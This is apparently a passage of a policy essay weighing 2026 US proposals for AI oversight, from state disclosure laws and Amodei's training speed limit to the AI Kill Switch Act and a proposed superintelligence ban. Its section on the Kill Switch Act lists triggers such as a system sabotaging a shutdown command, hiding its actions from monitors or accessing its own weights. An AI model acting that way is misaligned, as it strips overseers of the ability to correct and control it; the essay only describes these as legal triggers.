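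The federal bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by 3 January, and their sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and their leaders have joined calls for AI legislation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). President Trump can veto whatever they pass, but Ed Mills, an analyst quoted by Freedom Bunker, thinks Democrats could attach AI rules to routine bills that have to pass.

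### Reports and audits

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It requires them to report serious incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

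These laws give officials information but not the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model, which makes the laws hard, though not impossible, to use illiberally. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that another California law, which made social media companies report how they dealt with hate speech and disinformation, probably violated the First Amendment. SB 53 is less vulnerable to such a challenge because it requires companies to report on catastrophic risks, and their answers don't reveal a political position. New York has placed its AI oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, whose former head was accused in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* of pressing insurers to drop the NRA as a customer. But she had great power over insurers, and the department will have much less over AI companies because the law mainly lets the state seek fines.

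Ball draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable rules near this point. He opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53, partly because the new "reasoning" models had impressed him. He argues that transparency and whistleblower protection would help in almost any future, while most other rules depend on guesses about how the technology will develop. He would also accept something close to audits, in which private bodies supervise AI companies and the government supervises those bodies. His model is banking, where examiners send a bank a list of "matters requiring attention" instead of approving each product.

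The comparison is less mild than it sounds, because American regulators can also close a failing bank, and examiners' findings are normally confidential. But Ball's choice of target would do a lot to answer the slippery-slope objection. He would decide which companies to cover by their research and development spending, which they already record for tax purposes, rather than by the computing used to train a model. A compute threshold that falls as training becomes cheaper eventually covers small groups. A student with a good idea would never meet a spending threshold, so the rules couldn't stop the student either, which makes the approach suitable for people who, like Ball, will settle for 95 per cent.

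Mowshowitz has the opposite worry, that these laws are too weak. He doesn't know how anyone could write a risk-report requirement that a reluctant company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate policy of its own. Auditors might notice such gaps, but the law also has to specify what happens when they do.

Congress may replace the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require safety plans, incident reports and reviews by independent organisations (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). It would also stop states from adding substantive requirements on the same subjects. On 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand, but she hadn't published the text a week later (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an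 AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

### Permission to release a model

The proposed Senate bill would move the government from reading reports to giving permission. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are discussing a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Officials could also block certain models they judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators hadn't settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Thune and Cruz will also lose their posts as majority leader and committee chairman in January.

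The charge of illiberalism becomes serious when an official can hold back a company's product, because that power gives the official the kind of leverage that Sacks fears would lead to censorship. Under a disclosure law, by contrast, a company that ignores an official's opinion may face embarrassment or a fine.

The law's scope would matter a great deal. Cruz says he is working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, and a judge could easily see that disinformation is neither. The right to sue would give companies limited protection, because leading models are often only months ahead of their rivals. If a company won its case after a year, its model would already be outdated. Most companies would therefore prefer to give officials what they wanted, unless the court had to decide within weeks.

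### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause but goes further than the senators. His principles would apply only to frontier companies, which would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model, whenever they began to use one internally, and before they released one. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. Outside evaluators would also work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.

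Under the proposal by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He wants them to follow a clear procedure, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). They could also block models that reached certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei prefers such thresholds to caps on computing power and would have a qualified agency set them. His essay proposes no values for the thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

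Capability thresholds track danger more closely than compute thresholds, and they don't become less effective as training methods improve. But they require more judgement. An inspector can count chips, but two experts may disagree about whether a model can help make a bioweapon, and even more about whether a company's safety has improved in proportion to its model's capabilities. If the agency can decide whether a company has complied after seeing the model, the company can't know in advance whether it is obeying the law.

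The most novel part is the speed limit, which would make a company that trained a much more capable model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. The company could still use the model for safety work immediately. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. Enforcing the limit would mean checking what AI systems do inside a few companies. This is a form of research restriction, but it is much less intrusive than following researchers around.

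Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day wait would use up a quarter to a half of that lead if all progress stopped, but staff could keep working with the previous model, so the loss would be smaller. The larger concern is that, without a limit on extensions, the agency could turn the wait into something close to an indefinite pause for one company, with no vote in Congress.

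Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker also reports his complaint that companies with many lawyers end up writing the rules meant for them. This second objection is weaker because Amodei's plan exempts smaller companies, so its direct costs fall on Anthropic and its nearest rivals, though a leader could still gain if regulators held back a challenger as it reached the frontier. But nothing Amodei proposes about testing or evaluators constrains a regulator who dislikes a company, and Anthropic has recently dealt with such officials.

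### An emergency shutdown

The AI Kill Switch Act, by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the technical ability to slow, restrict or shut down their models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order them to use it. The bill wouldn't give the government its own switch or direct access to a company's servers.

The bill covers only AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, an order would be allowed if an AI system's unintended behaviour killed at least ten people or did $100 million of economic damage. It would also be allowed if a system sabotaged a shutdown command, hid its actions from monitors or gained access to its own weights. The response must be proportionate,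 so officials might first have a company disable one feature. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could later go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but it would have to obey in the meantime. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of $20 million a day.

In some respects this power is milder than the one the senators are discussing, because officials could use it only after something had gone wrong and would have to name the incident. By contrast, Anthropic says it had about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics when the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to its models in June. But one of the bill's triggers is a system pursuing a goal its developer never intended, whether or not it did any harm. Developers often see small examples of that, so an official looking for a pretext would probably start with this trigger.

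In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute says the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use the act quickly enough to stop a real emergency, and far more likely to misuse it. He adds that companies may treat the legal standard as all the safety they need. His point about speed is fair, since an AI system could do a lot of damage while officials consulted one another. But the requirement to keep a working switch would still help, because the company could use the switch without waiting for an order.

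The bill may not cover the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it. The attack began in a test that included an unreleased model, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to customers. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends. If Congress doesn't, the bill is likely to return, because Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House from January.

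### A ban that reaches everyone

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, says that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set up rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke or tried to circumvent the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and a permanent end to their business.

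The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence in two ways. One is AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other is AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the American government.

The first definition is far too broad for a criminal law. Leading models already match people at a broad range of written tasks, so a prosecutor could argue that the ban covers products on sale today, and that the agency has to supervise their destruction. The clause about modification could also cover open-weight models. Someone who installed one on a home computer might be deploying superintelligence, depending on how the final text defined "deploy". The sponsors surely don't intend this. Sanders told the Associated Press he was worried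 about a system smarter than people that "could act independently of human control", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

The sponsors compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But people know whether they have plutonium, while a developer may not find out what a model can do until after training it. Yudkowsky defends a ban on the grounds that people could predict the law's force and avoid it, but this definition makes that hard to do. The threat of dissolution makes the problem worse, because few companies would risk it to challenge an official's reading of an unclear phrase in court.

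The pause has no fixed end date, so a slow agency, or a president who never staffed it, could prolong it indefinitely. Supporters would reply that companies shouldn't build such systems before anyone has written the rules. That is a reasonable case for a pause, but Congress could still require a vote to continue it after a year or two.

The slippery slope is also most plausible for a ban that applies to everyone. A partial rule is expected to miss some people, but a ban meant to stop everyone fails whenever one person gets through, and officials will then ask for more ways to monitor people. The summary proposes no surveillance of homes, but a government that took the aim of stopping everyone literally would come under pressure to add it once dangerous training no longer needed large data centres.

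### Safeguards and doubts about them

Drafters could limit most of these dangers, starting with definitions. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), an earlier House draft by Obernolte and Trahan counted a risk as catastrophic only if a model could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property, in one of a few ways, such as a cyberattack or help with weapons of mass destruction. Thresholds like these leave officials little room to count offensive opinions as catastrophic risks.

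But narrow definitions go out of date. If training costs fall threefold a year, a model that takes $1 billion of computing today will fall below the Kill Switch Act's $100 million limit in about two years. Congress could lower the limit without reaching ordinary people, because the revenue test would still exclude them. But after an incident that the law did not cover, Congress would be more tempted to broaden the triggers instead.

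Courts can check officials only if a case reaches them in time and the statute sets a standard that judges can enforce. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that a technology firm, Legion LegalTech, sued over the June export controls. The government lifted the controls before any court had ruled and reserved the right to reconsider. The court that would hear appeals under the Kill Switch Act has already read a loosely worded procurement law in the Pentagon's favour. A short deadline and a requirement that officials prove the danger would help more than a right to appeal alone.

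The House draft's transparency and audit rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. An expiry date suits coercive powers better than disclosure rules, which do little harm if they stay in force. A shutdown order, for example, could lapse after 30 days unless a judge extended it. Congress may renew powers out of habit, as it did with phone surveillance, so the law should also require officials to publish how often they use these powers and why.

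If officials published their criteria, companies would know what they had to do, and outsiders could check whether officials treated all companies alike. Officials could publish the danger threshold and the reasons for each decision but still keep the test questions secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass.

The regulator should be separate from the intelligence agencies because an agency that wants a powerful model for its own use may have a motive to delay everyone else's. In June Trump gave the NSA a leading part in deciding which models need review, and he also told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The House draft would give oversight to a civilian office in the Commerce Department. The Kill Switch Act is in between, because the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide but would have to consult the Director of National Intelligence, according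 to a press release from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). Some link is hard to avoid, since intelligence agencies may be the only ones who know that a foreign government has stolen a model, but they could supply that evidence without having a say in the decision. Civilian control wouldn't guarantee restraint either, since the Commerce Department shut off Anthropic's models.

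None of these safeguards covers an informal request backed by an unspoken threat. Congress could forbid officials to pressure AI companies over their models' output, and let the companies sue if they did. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House's legislative framework of March 2026 asked for a ban on the government "coercing technology providers" to alter AI-generated content. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), the House draft called only for a study of such pressure. A company that depended on the agency's goodwill might still be afraid to sue, so the law would work better if users and employees could sue too.

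Le Pogam's question about who restrains the officials may be easier to answer in 2027 than usual, because a Democratic Congress will be writing rules for a Republican administration to enforce. Neither party knows who will enforce them after the 2028 election.
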